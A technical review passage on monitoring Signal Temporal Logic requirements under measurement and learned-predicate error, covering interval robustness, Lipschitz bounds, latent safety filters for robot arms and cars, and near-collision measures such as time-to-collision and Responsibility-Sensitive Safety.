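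Baird and colleagues tested the method on recordings of a miniature blimp, with errors of ±0.02 m in position and ±0.075 m/s in velocity. Their formula restricted the blimp's position and speed. The interval calculation took 0.0073 s per time step, compared with 0.0035 s for ordinary robustness, which is roughly the time needed to monitor two signals instead of one. Intervals can also represent an uncertain threshold, as in a second example where the lower limit of a permitted range was known only to lie between 0.68 and 0.72.

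If only the verdict matters, three labels can replace the numbers. Wright and Stark (2020), in *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, mark each moment as true, false or unknown and combine the labels using Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic. *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) obtains the same rules by treating an undetermined value as the set containing both true and false. "True and unknown" is unknown, but "false and unknown" is false, because both parts must be true for the whole to be true. One definite violation therefore makes an "always" formula false, however many other steps are undecided. The labels give the same verdict as the intervals, but they do not show how close an undecided case was to being decided. In the robot's first interval, the lower value of −0.05 shows that reducing the goal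 error from 0.2 m to 0.15 m would be enough to decide the case.

Researchers first used robustness intervals to monitor signals that are still arriving, as in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015). *mstlo* (2026) describes a current tool with the same option. If the robot's values were exact but the monitor had received only steps 0 to 3, the clearance part would be [−∞, 0.3], because later samples could lower the value but not raise it above the 0.3 set at step 3. This interval shrinks to a single number as the remaining samples arrive, whereas an interval caused by grounding error remains after the run ends.

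### Overestimates and underestimates

If a formula contains no "not", only overestimated predicate values can produce a false "satisfied" verdict. We can remove each "not" by first moving it inward until it applies directly to a predicate. For example, "not (φ and ψ)" becomes "not φ or not ψ", and "not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ". We then drop the "not" and reverse the sign of that predicate's h. The formula's value is now computed using only minimums and maximums, and neither can rise when its inputs fall.

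Hoxha and colleagues build their monitor on this property. They bound only how far a learned value can exceed the true one, subtract that bound from each learned value, and evaluate the formula on the results. The monitor reports "safe" if the final lower bound is positive and "uncertain" otherwise. It has no "violated" verdict, which would require an upper bound on ρ and therefore a bound on how far a learned value can fall below the true one.

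One-sided bounds help most when a predicate is cautious by design. Suppose the learned clearance is at most 0.05 m too high but up to 0.4 m too low, and the learned goal distance is at most 0.1 m too low but up to 0.3 m too high. The clearance part has a lower value of 0.25 and the goal part a lower value of 0.05, so the formula is satisfied. A symmetric margin of 0.4 m would have rejected it.

An engineer has to check the sign of each predicate after moving the negations into the predicates. Consider the rule "if a person is within 1.5 m, drive at 0.3 m/s or less". Written with "not" and "or", it means that either 1.5 − c ≥ 0 is false or 0.3 − v ≥ 0 is true, where c is the clearance and v is the speed. Moving the negation turns the first predicate into c − 1.5. The dangerous error is overestimating c, which means underestimating 1.5 − c. An engineer who had bounded only overestimates of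 1.5 − c would therefore have limited only the harmless error.

Sometimes errors in both directions are dangerous. A robot that must follow a person at a distance c between 1 m and 3 m has the predicates c − 1 and 3 − c. Overestimating c makes the first too high, and underestimating it makes the second too high.

### Where intervals are too wide

Interval STL can fail to decide a requirement that cannot be violated. One example is the requirement "c ≥ 1.0 or c ≤ 1.2" for a clearance c, with an estimate of 1.1 m and an error of up to 0.2 m. Both predicates have the value 0.1 at the estimate, so both have the interval [−0.1, 0.3], and so does the "or". Because this interval contains both negative and positive values, the verdict is undecided. Yet every possible clearance satisfies at least one of the two predicates, and the true value of the formula lies between 0.1 and 0.3.

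The calculation goes wrong because it treats the two predicates' errors as unrelated. The first predicate is at its lowest when c is 0.9 and the second when c is 1.3, but c cannot be both. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, give the simplest case of this dependency problem. If x lies between −10 and 10, interval arithmetic computes x − x as [−20, 20] instead of 0. They instead write the uncertain quantity as x + 10e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and use the same e wherever the quantity appears, so the two error terms cancel.

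Intervals that are too wide produce more undecided verdicts but no wrong ones. Baird and colleagues prove that the interval is exact if the formula has no negations and no predicate falls when an uncertain quantity rises. All the predicates then reach their lowest values together. The robot's formula meets these conditions if we use −d instead of d as the uncertain quantity and the errors in clearance and goal distance can occur in any combination.

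Outside these conditions, the loss depends on the formula. Baird and colleagues compared their intervals with exact ones for a simulated system whose formula contained both predicates and their opposites. Their intervals were exact in 107 of 119 time steps and at most 10% too wide in 116. Computing them took 0.0014 s on average, compared with 0.015 s for the exact ones. Wright and Stark studied a much harder case, a model of a genetic oscillator with nine interacting variables and a polynomial predicate. Plain interval evaluation returned "unknown" at every moment. By keeping the relationships between the variables in symbolic form, they verified the property at the start of the run and for a short time afterwards. The symbolic calculation was slower, but evaluating the polynomial predicate only at times that could affect the overall result cut its monitoring time by 65%.

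Errors can also be linked across time. Finkbeiner and colleagues divide a sensor's error into a constant offset, such as a calibration fault, and noise that differs with each measurement. Suppose the person-following robot measures 0.9 m at one step and 3.1 m at another, and its sensor's only error is a constant offset of up to 0.2 m. Either true distance could be within the permitted range of 1 m to 3 m, so interval STL returns "undecided". But the first is within range only if the sensor reads too low, and the second only if it reads too high. A constant offset cannot be in both directions, so the robot certainly broke the rule.

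Their own example is a warehouse robot that tracks its position by adding up measured distances. The live monitor raises an alarm when more than 65% of the range of possible positions lies beyond a limit. At two positions along one path, the error range crossed a limit, but not by enough to trigger the alarm. An analysis of the complete run proved that no real path could fit the measurements and stay within the limits, because staying within them at both positions would require opposite calibration errors.

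*Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) calls a monitor complete if it gives a verdict whenever the measurements determine one. Interval STL is not complete. A complete check may have to store every earlier measurement and reconsider it whenever a new one arrives. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore use the complete check only for recorded runs and accept missing some verdicts in live monitoring, where memory use must not grow.

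### From errors in the state to errors in the predicate

Many models estimate positions and leave the predicate function to calculate the distance. Their error bound then concerns the state, and it has to be converted. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function can change:

|h(x) − h(x̂)| ≤ L · ‖x − x̂‖,

where x̂ is the estimated state and ‖x − x̂‖ is the size of its error. If the state error is at most r, the predicate error is at most L · r.

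The distance to a fixed point has L = 1, since moving by 0.2 m cannot change it by more than 0.2 m. If the robot's position may be wrong by up to 0.1 m and the pedestrian's by up to 0.2 m, the distance between them may be wrong by up to 0.3 m.

The constant L depends on how the predicate is written. "At least 1 m away" can be written as distance − 1 ≥ 0 or as distance² − 1 ≥ 0, and programmers often choose the second because it avoids a square root. For distances up to 5 m, L is 1 for the first version and 10 for the second. If the pedestrian is measured at 1.5 m with an error of at most 0.2 m, the first version gives 0.5 ± 0.2, so the requirement is satisfied. The second gives 1.25 ± 2, so the verdict is undecided, even though both versions express the same requirement and use the same measurement.

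Akella, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures*, extend the conversion to whole formulas. For two signals s and z, they show that

|ρ(s) − ρ(z)| ≤ L · ‖s − z‖,

where ‖s − z‖ has to be the largest difference between the signals at any time (the paper's definition prints a minimum, but the argument needs the maximum). The constant for a combined formula is the largest constant of any of its parts. If s satisfies the formula, the signals z for which L · ‖s − z‖ is at most ρ(s) form a tube of satisfying signals around it, which Akella and colleagues use to control a robot. They take one demonstration that meets the requirement and adjust the robot's commands so that it stays inside the tube.

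They also prove that every atomic statement has a suitable predicate function, but the function in the proof doesn't help in choosing a margin. It is minus the distance to the set of states where the statement is true, so it is zero throughout that set and never positive. A designer needs a function that increases as the state moves deeper into the set, such as the distance to the set's boundary.

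A planner can use the same inequality before the robot moves. Vlahakis, Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2025), in *Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, split each agent's motion into a planned trajectory z and a deviation caused by random disturbances. If the deviation is at most r with probability 95%, the planner replaces the requirement ρ(z) ≥ 0 with

ρ(z) ≥ L · r.

The deviation can lower the robustness degree by at most L · r, so the actual motion satisfies the formula with probability at least 95%. With this method, called constraint tightening, the planner still solves a problem without random variables, but with a stricter limit.

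For the robot in the running example, L is 1 for both distances. If r is 0.2 m, the predicted plan fails the tightened constraint because its robustness degree is 0.15. A plan with the same clearances that ends 0.30 m from the goal instead of 0.35 m has a robustness degree of 0.20 and passes.

Vlahakis and colleagues tested their method on ten simulated agents over 100 time steps. Each agent had to visit two regions in turn and avoid three obstacles, and certain groups had to meet along the way. The bounds on the deviations, which came from recorded disturbances, ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 across groups. The agents satisfied the formula in 97 of 100 runs, which is consistent with the 95% target, though 100 runs cannot test that figure precisely. An earlier method, which added up the failure probabilities of separate events, could guarantee at most 70% on this example, even when given the exact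 distribution of the disturbances. The deviations here came from the agents' motion, not from faulty perception, but the inequality is the same for both.

Baird and colleagues instead tighten the constraint by requiring the lower end of the formula's interval to be at least zero, which uses a separate error for each predicate. In their simulation, the planner took 0.46 s per step, compared with 0.15 s for one that ignored the uncertainty.

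### Bounding the states or the result

Using a Lipschitz constant means assuming the fastest possible change everywhere, which is why the bound on the squared distance was so loose. If the pedestrian is between 1.3 m and 1.7 m away, that bound puts distance² − 1 between −0.75 and 3.25, but its actual range is 0.69 to 1.89. *pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) finds such ranges by optimisation. It starts with a reachable set for each time step, a region that should contain the system's state at that time. For each predicate, it computes the smallest and largest values of h in that region, then combines these intervals using the rules of interval STL.

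The reachable sets come from simulations, so the guarantee is probabilistic. In the experiments, 1,500 simulated trajectories determine an ellipsoid for every time step, and another 1,500 test how often a trajectory leaves the ellipsoids. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" means that at least a stated share of new trajectories will have a robustness degree inside the interval, and "probably" means that there is a small chance this statement is false because the test trajectories were unrepresentative.

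Krasowski and colleagues applied the method to a simulated quadrotor. For five seconds, the quadrotor had to stay below 1.5 m, and above 0.85 m after the first second, and always keep either its speed or its rate of rotation low. They compared pacSTL with a direct method that computes ρ for each simulated flight and bounds those values without using reachable sets.

| | pacSTL | Direct method |
|---|---|---|
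| Interval for ρ | [0.0350, 0.1305] | [0.0631, 0.1195] |
| Share of new flights inside the interval | at least 90.88% | at least 97.78% |
| Chance that this guarantee is false | at most 10⁻⁹ | at most 10⁻⁹ |
| Average running time | 0.4 s | 6.6 s |

Both intervals are positive, so both methods return "satisfied" with the stated probability. The direct method gives a narrower interval and a higher probability. Most of its extra time is the 6.1 s spent simulating flights, while the 0.4 s for pacSTL excludes the flights used to construct its reachable sets. pacSTL has the advantage when the formula changes, for example to a minimum height of 0.95 m, because it can reuse the same sets, but its bound is looser. In a further check with 150,000 simulated flights, every robustness degree fell inside the pacSTL interval, compared with the guaranteed 90.88%.

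The optimisation step limits which predicates the method can handle. It can compute exact minimums and maximums of linear and quadratic functions over convex sets, which covers heights, speeds and squared distances. A neural network that computes a clearance from a latent state is neither linear nor quadratic, so bounding its output would require a different technique.

Hoxha and colleagues faced a similar choice about where to apply the error bound for learned predicates. One of their monitors estimates seven predicate values at each step, subtracts a bound from each, and then applies the temporal operators. The other uses a network trained to estimate the results of the temporal operators directly, such as the smallest clearance over the last 16 steps, and subtracts a bound from those. For a requirement on the clearance in front of a simulated robot over 16 steps, the first monitor had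 to subtract 2.25 and the second only 0.56, both for 90% reliability at a randomly chosen time. Over a single step, the first did better, subtracting 0.21 against 0.33, because individual values are easier to learn. Which monitor does better also depends on the guarantee. On recorded Waymo driving scenes, with a bound that had to hold throughout each scene, the first monitor had to subtract 4.27 for the 16-step requirement and the second 8.78.

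## Getting meaningful distances from learned predicates

A safety margin compares the robustness degree with an error bound, and in the robot example both are in metres. A trained network's output may have the correct sign but an arbitrary magnitude, in which case a margin of 0.2 does not correspond to any particular distance.

Suppose a programmer multiplies the robot's clearance predicate, c − 1.0, and its goal predicate, 0.5 − d, by 10. Each predicate is still at least zero in exactly the same states, so no verdict changes. But the plan's robustness degree rises from 0.15 to 1.5, although the plan is no safer. The grounding error also grows tenfold, so comparing the robustness degree with ε gives the same result as before if ε is measured on the new scale.

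Uneven stretching is more harmful. Cubing a predicate also keeps its sign, but turns clearance margins of 0.3 m and 2 m into 0.027 and 8. An error of up to 0.2 m in the original margin then puts the first value anywhere between 0.001 and 0.125, and the second between 5.8 and 10.6. No single ε describes this error well, because its size now depends on how far away the pedestrian is. A network that has learned only the sign can distort its output similarly.

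A signed distance function avoids the distortion. For each state, it returns the distance to the nearest state where the verdict changes, positive if the statement is true and negative if it is false. The predicate c − 1.0 is a signed distance function of the robot's position, since a robot with a margin of 0.3 m has to move 0.3 m towards the pedestrian to reach the point where the verdict changes.

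### When a formula mixes units

Even well-behaved predicates are hard to combine if they measure different things. Suppose the robot must also finish with at least 60 s of battery life, and a plan has a clearance margin of 0.3 m and a battery margin of 40 s. "And" returns the smaller number, 0.3, which is the clearance margin. If the programmer switches to millimetres, the margins become 300 and 40, and "and" returns the battery margin instead. The predicate with numerically smaller values tends to dominate under "and", and the one with larger values tends to dominate under "or". Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, note that the combined value then has no direct physical interpretation, and that their more expressive logic inherits this limitation from STL.

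The choice of units cannot affect a verdict from interval STL. Each predicate's lower value, ĥ − ε, has the same sign in metres as in millimetres, and the sign of a minimum or maximum depends only on the signs of its inputs. But using the size of ρ can lead to a wrong decision. For example, if the battery estimate may be wrong by 50 s, the plan is undecided, but a designer who compares the result of 0.3 with the clearance error of 0.2 m would accept it.

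Search algorithms also use the size of ρ. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, studied tools that look for a violation by repeatedly changing a system's inputs to lower ρ. One requirement was that a simulated car's speed always stay below a limit and its engine below 4,780 revolutions per minute. The researchers multiplied the speed and its limit by different factors, which leaves the requirement unchanged, and ran an existing tool, Breach, 30 times on each of five versions with different speed limits.

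| Speed multiplied by | Violations found by Breach (average out of 30) | Violations found by Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

Only the speed limit could be broken in this model. Breach lowered the speed value when it was small enough to set the minimum. When the speed values were large, the engine value set the minimum, so Breach kept searching for a violation of a condition that always holds. Zhang and colleagues avoid comparing the two values by working on one half of the requirement at a time, chosen according to how much progress the search has made on it.

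### Normalising predicates

The usual remedy is to put all predicates on a common scale before combining them. Chalupa and colleagues suggest dividing by known operating limits. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) rescales every signal to the range from −1 to 1 for its averaged robustness measure. A margin is then a fraction of the range, so the choice of range can change which predicate determines the result. With a clearance range of 10 m and a battery life of 7,200 s, the robot's margins become 0.03 and 0.0056, and the battery margin determines the result. If the designer uses the sensor's full range of 100 m instead, the clearance margin falls to 0.003 and determines the result.

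Putting signals on a common scale does not reveal which condition is easier to violate, and Zhang and colleagues' results show that it can make a search less successful. When they multiplied the speed by 10, which brought it close to the engine's values as a simple normalisation would, Breach's success rate fell from 11.2 to 0.4.

Another common choice is tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (2022) uses it so that a speed of 60 mph does not outweigh an angle of 1.6°. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) gives the example of signals that stay between −3 and 3. Such signals can never satisfy x ≥ 10 or x ≥ 10,000,000, but the robustness degrees for these two conditions differ by a factor of about a million. After tanh, both are close to −1.

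Applying tanh helps a network learn from robustness values, because outliers no longer dominate, but it is less helpful for safety margins. The output still depends on units, since 0.3 m becomes 0.29 and 30 cm becomes 1.00. Tanh also compresses differences between large margins, turning 3 and 5 into 0.995 and 0.9999. And because no output exceeds 1, a battery predicate with an error of 50 s could never pass a margin of 50. An engineer who wants tanh values should subtract the error first, then apply tanh.

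For accepting or rejecting a plan, it is natural to divide each predicate's margin by its error bound. A margin of 0.3 m with an error bound of 0.2 m becomes 1.5, and a margin of 40 s with an error bound of 50 s becomes 0.8. The "and" takes the smaller value, 0.8, which is below 1, so the plan is undecided. If every "not" applies directly to a predicate, requiring a result of at least 1 accepts the same plans as requiring a lower value of at least zero in interval STL. After this scaling, a margin of 1 has the same meaning for every predicate, but the method needs an error bound for each one.

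Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, use a normalised value that measures how often a predicate keeps its present truth value across possible futures, rather than a distance. They apply it to traffic-rule predicates such as "in the same lane", for which a precise distance is hard to define. They sample possible future trajectories of the car, find the share in which the truth value stays the same, and rescale it to between −1 and 1. Because the sampling is too slow to run while driving, they train a statistical model called a Gaussian process to predict the result from the current traffic situation. If the predicted sign disagrees with a direct true-or-false check, they set the value to about zero.

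The result is useful for planning, since a high value means the car is unlikely to break the rule soon. But a car driving parallel to a lane marking, 5 cm inside it, could get a high value even though a 10 cm position error would change whether it is judged to satisfy the rule. The sign correction also needs a reliable true-or-false check, which a robot with only a camera does not have.

### Three kinds of learned predicate

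Whether a learned predicate can have an error bound depends on what its output measures and on the data used to train it.

| Learned predicate | What the output measures | Training data | Available error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressed quantity | a physical amount, such as metres of clearance | observations with measured values | largest difference from measured values, in the same unit |
| Classifier score | which side of a boundary a state is on | observations labelled safe or failed | rate of wrong labels |
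| Distance between embeddings | how different two encodings are | none, or pairs with known distances | rate of missed failures at a chosen cut-off |

An engineer can compute the grounding error of a regressed quantity directly by comparing estimates with measurements on held-out data. Waldner and colleagues' probe and Hoxha and colleagues' vision monitor both estimate such quantities. But someone needs the measurements, and some requirements have no obvious quantity to measure. For example, a person can see at a glance whether a bag of sweets has spilled, but would struggle to say how close it is to spilling.

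Training a classifier requires only labels that say whether the predicate holds. However, the classifier's grounding error is not well defined, because any function with the correct sign could serve as the true h.

An embedding is the vector that an encoder produces from an image or another input, and the distance between two embeddings can be computed without labels. Kapoor and colleagues' gripper monitor uses such distances. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user show the robot an image of a situation to avoid. The filter computes the cosine similarity between that image's encoding and the current latent state. This similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

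Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car whose true position was known. With the world model's raw encodings, the filter classified 48% of the unsafe states as safe. That share fell to 8.2% after they trained a small network, called a projector, to transform the encodings so that their similarity matched a target computed from the car's true positions. The raw distances were therefore a poor guide to danger, and correcting them required the same kind of measurement that a regressed quantity needs. The researchers list this need for detailed labels as a limitation.

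The projector also discarded the car's heading, which determines where the car will go next. It kept the car's position, which determines the distance, but even a good distance cannot replace the latent state in predicting what happens next. The filter that used the original latent states kept the car safe for 92.4% of starting states, compared with 50.4% for one that used only projected states.

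### Latent Safety Filters

Nakamura and colleagues use a classifier score in their Latent Safety Filters, which override a robot's action if it would lead to an unavoidable failure. People or a simulator label each recorded observation as safe or failed, and the encoder turns it into a latent state z. A small network then learns a score ℓ(z) that should be positive for safe states and negative for failed ones. Training minimises the hinge loss

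average of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) over safe states + average of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) over failed states,

where δ is a positive number chosen in advance. A safe state adds nothing to the loss once its score reaches δ, and a failed state adds nothing once its score falls to −δ. If δ were zero, a network that returned zero for every state would have a perfect loss. With a positive δ, that network has a loss of 2δ, so it has to separate the two groups.

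The loss encourages scores with the correct sign but does not make them reflect distance. Suppose δ = 1 and there are two safe states, one 0.1 m from an obstacle and the other 5 m away. Scores of 1 and 1 give zero loss, but so do scores of 7 and 2, which rank the nearer state as safer. δ only sets the scale of the scores, so it is not a safety margin either. Doubling both δ and all the scores doubles the loss but leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged.

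A state can be safe now and still lead to certain failure, as when a robot has already pushed a block hard enough to topple it. The filter therefore computes a safety value for each latent state:

V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the highest V(z′) that any action can reach,

where z′ is the next latent state. Applied repeatedly, this rule returns the lowest future score under the best possible sequence of actions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) states it in that form. In STL terms, V(z) is the highest robustness degree that the robot can still achieve for "always ℓ(z) ≥ 0". The exact calculation is impractical for latent states with hundreds of entries, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. They also discount the future, which mixes some of the current score into the result.

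The robot carries out its planned action if the predicted next state has a value above a cut-off, and otherwise switches to the action with the highest safety value. In theory, the cut-off could be zero. Nakamura and colleagues chose 0.4 for a simulated arm and 0.3 for a real one, to allow for numerical errors and delays. These cut-offs have the form of safety margins, but nobody can convert them into centimetres or compare them with each other, because each is in the units of a different classifier.

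The filter's decisions were nevertheless good. In one simulation, a car had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The researchers compared the latent filter, which received images and the car's heading, with a privileged filter that had the car's true position and equations of motion and a formula for the obstacle.

| | Latent filter | Privileged filter |
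|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Unsafe states classified as safe (share of all states) | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe (share of all states) | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Starting states kept safe, out of 250 | 240 | 246 |

The F1 score combines the share of safe states that a filter labels safe with the share of its "safe" labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The latent filter was almost as accurate as the privileged one, and more of its errors were safe states labelled unsafe.

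A real robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The base policy had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it often grasped the bag in a way that tipped the sweets out. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, a reduction of 63.6%. In three of those four runs, it spilled only one sweet. The filter did not change the performance of a policy that already grasped the bag well.

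All of these results depend on whether V is above or below a cut-off. They are good evidence that a classifier can learn the boundary of a failure that nobody can write as a formula, but they do not test whether a state with V = 0.8 is further from failure than one with V = 0.4.

### Making the score change gradually

A follow-up tested this directly. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, wanted a filter that adjusts an action slightly instead of replacing it at the last moment. A control barrier function does this by limiting how fast the safety value may fall from one step to the next:

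V(next state) ≥ α · V(current state), with α between 0 and 1.

With α = 0.85, the rule allows a value of 1.0 to fall to 0.85 after one step and to 0.72 after two. Because the rule compares sizes and not only signs, the value must decline steadily as danger approaches. Classifier scores tend to stay near their maximum until just before the boundary and then drop suddenly, so all the candidate actions look equally safe until it is nearly too late.

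Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove a bound that links the steepness of V to the steepness of the score. If L is the score's Lipschitz constant, K is that of the system's motion and γ is the discount factor, then V has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L · max(1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γK)),

provided that γK is below 1. For γ = 0.9 and K = 1.05, the factor is 1.82. For γ = 0.99 and the same K, the condition fails and the bound does not apply. The theorem shows that a gradual score is enough for a gradual value. It does not show that a steep score must produce a steep value, although the paper draws this conclusion. The support for that comes from its experiments.

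Their remedy uses the same safe and failed labels with a different loss. One term raises the average score of safe states and lowers that of failed states. On its own, this term would make the scores grow without limit, so a second term, the gradient penalty, penalises slopes that differ from a chosen value at points sampled on straight lines between safe and failed latent states. These two terms determine the score only up to an added constant, so a hinge loss with δ = 0 puts the zero level at the failure boundary.

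On 100 simulated car trajectories, the penalty reduced the largest single-step change in score from 1.2 to 0.17 on average. The F1 score was 0.991 with the penalty and 0.981 without it, so smoothing the score did not make classification less accurate. The barrier rule then reduced the average size of the filter's corrections by 45%, compared with 13% without the penalty. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the smooth score started from larger corrections. The final averages were 1.1 and 1.3, with a wide spread in both cases.

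The results from the real arm are more convincing. The arm tried to lift the bag 60 times with each filter, and there were no spills.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to a safe action, with gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier rule, no gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier rule, with gradient penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

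The last two filters differ only in how the researchers trained the score, so the gradient penalty accounts for the improvement from 38% to 80%. With the smooth score, the filter could distinguish slightly risky actions from very risky ones, so the robot finished more often, though the filter did not prevent more spills.

### Limiting the slope by construction

A gradient penalty encourages a moderate slope but doesn't guarantee one. Computer graphics researchers have studied this problem in detail because rendering programs use signed distances to decide how far a ray can travel without hitting an object. If the distance is overestimated, the ray passes through the surface. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (Coiffier and Béthune, 2024) compares three ways to train a network to produce these distances.

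Most earlier methods use regression on exact signed distances. This works near the training points, but the learned function's slope can vary widely elsewhere. A gradient penalty brings the slope closer to 1, but training never reaches the exact minimum of the loss. In one example, the outline of a dolphin, the slope still exceeded 1 in places. Checking the slope after training is also hard, because computing the exact Lipschitz constant (the maximum slope) of an ordinary network is NP-hard, and no efficient general method is known.

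Coiffier and Béthune instead build the network from layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The constant of the whole network is at most the product of those of its layers, so it cannot exceed 1 either, even during training. Such a network cannot overestimate the distance to its own zero level. If p is the nearest point where f is zero, then

|f(x)| = |f(x) − f(p)| ≤ ‖x − p‖.

A network that always returned zero would satisfy this too, so training also has to make the score as steep as the limit allows. The hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss does this using only labels, y = 1 for one class and y = −1 for the other:

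−y · f(x) + λ · max(0, m − y · f(x)),

where m is a small margin and λ sets the weight of the hinge term. The ordinary hinge loss stops rewarding a higher score once the state is past δ. Here the first term always rewards a higher score for a safe state and a lower one for a failed state, and only the slope limit holds them back. The way to separate the classes furthest is to let the score change by 1 for every unit of distance.

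*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best possible function under this loss is the signed distance, up to a shift of m. The proof requires training examples of the second class to fill all the space outside the first, apart from a narrow gap. That is realistic for the two- and three-dimensional shapes in Coiffier and Béthune's tests. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random samples almost never fall near the boundary, so Béthune and colleagues repeatedly generate new examples close to the current estimate of the boundary. They report competitive results on tabular data and images, but a robot's recordings of failures are unlikely to surround the safe region so completely.

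The slope limit does not have to make a classifier less accurate. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that for any network classifier there is a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same decisions, but it does not prove that training will find that network.

For a filter on a world model, these methods measure distance between latent states, not between objects in the room, so a score of 0.3 still does not mean 0.3 m. The score does protect against errors in predicting the latent state. Engineers can measure these errors by encoding the image that arrives later and comparing the result with the prediction. If the two are never more than 0.3 apart and the score's slope is at most 1, a predicted score above 0.3 guarantees that the score of the actual latent state is positive. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites a related 2025 result that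 a latent barrier function keeps the real system safe if its margin is proportional to the error of the latent dynamics.

This guarantee covers only the prediction error. If the classifier puts the failure boundary in the wrong place, a small slope does not correct it. And if the encoder maps a full bag and a torn one to the same latent state, the classifier gives them the same score, however carefully it was trained.

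## Setting thresholds for vague notions such as near-collision

Even when a learned predicate estimates distances accurately, an engineer has to decide which distances count as too close. "Never come near a collision" is clear enough for a human driver, but an STL formula needs a quantity to measure and a threshold for "near". Road-safety researchers have proposed such quantities and thresholds since the 1970s but have not agreed on which to use.

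### Why near-collision has no natural cut-off

A collision is easy to define because two objects either touch or do not. Near-collisions are harder to define, as McClafferty and Walker (2024) explain in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*. They work with recordings from ordinary drivers' cars, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute sorts into crashes and near-crashes. A near-crash must not be a crash, must not be planned, and must require a rapid evasive manoeuvre by at least one road user. The difficulty is in defining "rapid". The institute's guidance mentions an available response time of 2 s or less, but adds that this is "not an absolute threshold".

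A driver with 0.5 s to respond is in a near-crash, but a driver with 10 s is not. Taking away a hundredth of a second never seems to turn an event that isn't a near-crash into one, yet 950 such steps lead from 10 s to 0.5 s. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox and call words that give rise to it vague. Some of the times in between are borderline cases, which competent speakers hesitate to classify either way.

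An ISO standard that McClafferty and Walker describe compares the deceleration a driver needs to avoid a crash with the most the car can produce. Once the needed deceleration exceeds that maximum, braking can no longer prevent the crash. This gives a physical threshold between a near-crash and a crash, but no similar threshold separates ordinary driving from a near-crash.

People can also disagree about an event when they have the same measurements. McClafferty and Walker asked three experienced raters to grade 76 near-crashes on a four-level scale from critical to low severity, with each level explained only by a short phrase. The raters worked separately and had video, speed and acceleration records, and radar data where available. For some events, their grades differed by two or more levels. Agreement improved after the researchers wrote fuller definitions and trained the raters. Everyone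 had already accepted these events as near-crashes, so the test measured disagreement about severity, not about what counts as a near-crash.

### Measures of closeness

Let g be the gap between two road users and v the speed at which it is closing.

| Measure | Definition | Value for a 12 m gap closing at 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | g | 12 m |
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | g / v | 2.0 s |
| Required deceleration | v² / (2g) | 1.5 m/s² |
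| Post-encroachment time | time between one road user leaving a shared area and the other entering it | applies only to crossing paths |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | g compared with a safe distance | depends on both speeds |

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until contact if both road users keep their present speed and direction. Required deceleration is the minimum constant braking that would remove the speed difference before the gap closes. Post-encroachment time needs no assumption about future motion, but nobody can measure it until both road users have passed. A planner can predict it beforehand from a world model's imagined trajectory.

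These measures can rank the same events differently. Required deceleration equals v / (2 · TTC), so at a fixed TTC it grows with closing speed. A car closing at 6 m/s on a vehicle 12 m ahead has a TTC of 2.0 s, and so does a car closing at 20 m/s on a vehicle 40 m ahead. If both drivers take 1 s to react, the first must then brake at 3 m/s² and the second at 10 m/s². One study that McClafferty and Walker review assumed 8 m/s² for emergency braking, and at that rate only the first driver would avoid a collision.

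TTC also ignores what would happen if someone changed speed. Two cars travelling at 20 m/s with 12 m between them have an infinite TTC and a required deceleration of zero, although the rear driver would probably hit the front car if it braked hard. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017, covers this case with a safe following distance:

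d = v_r τ + ½ a τ² + (v_r + a τ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, τ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking it will apply afterwards, and B is the maximum braking the front car might apply. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The corresponding STL predicate is h = g − d.

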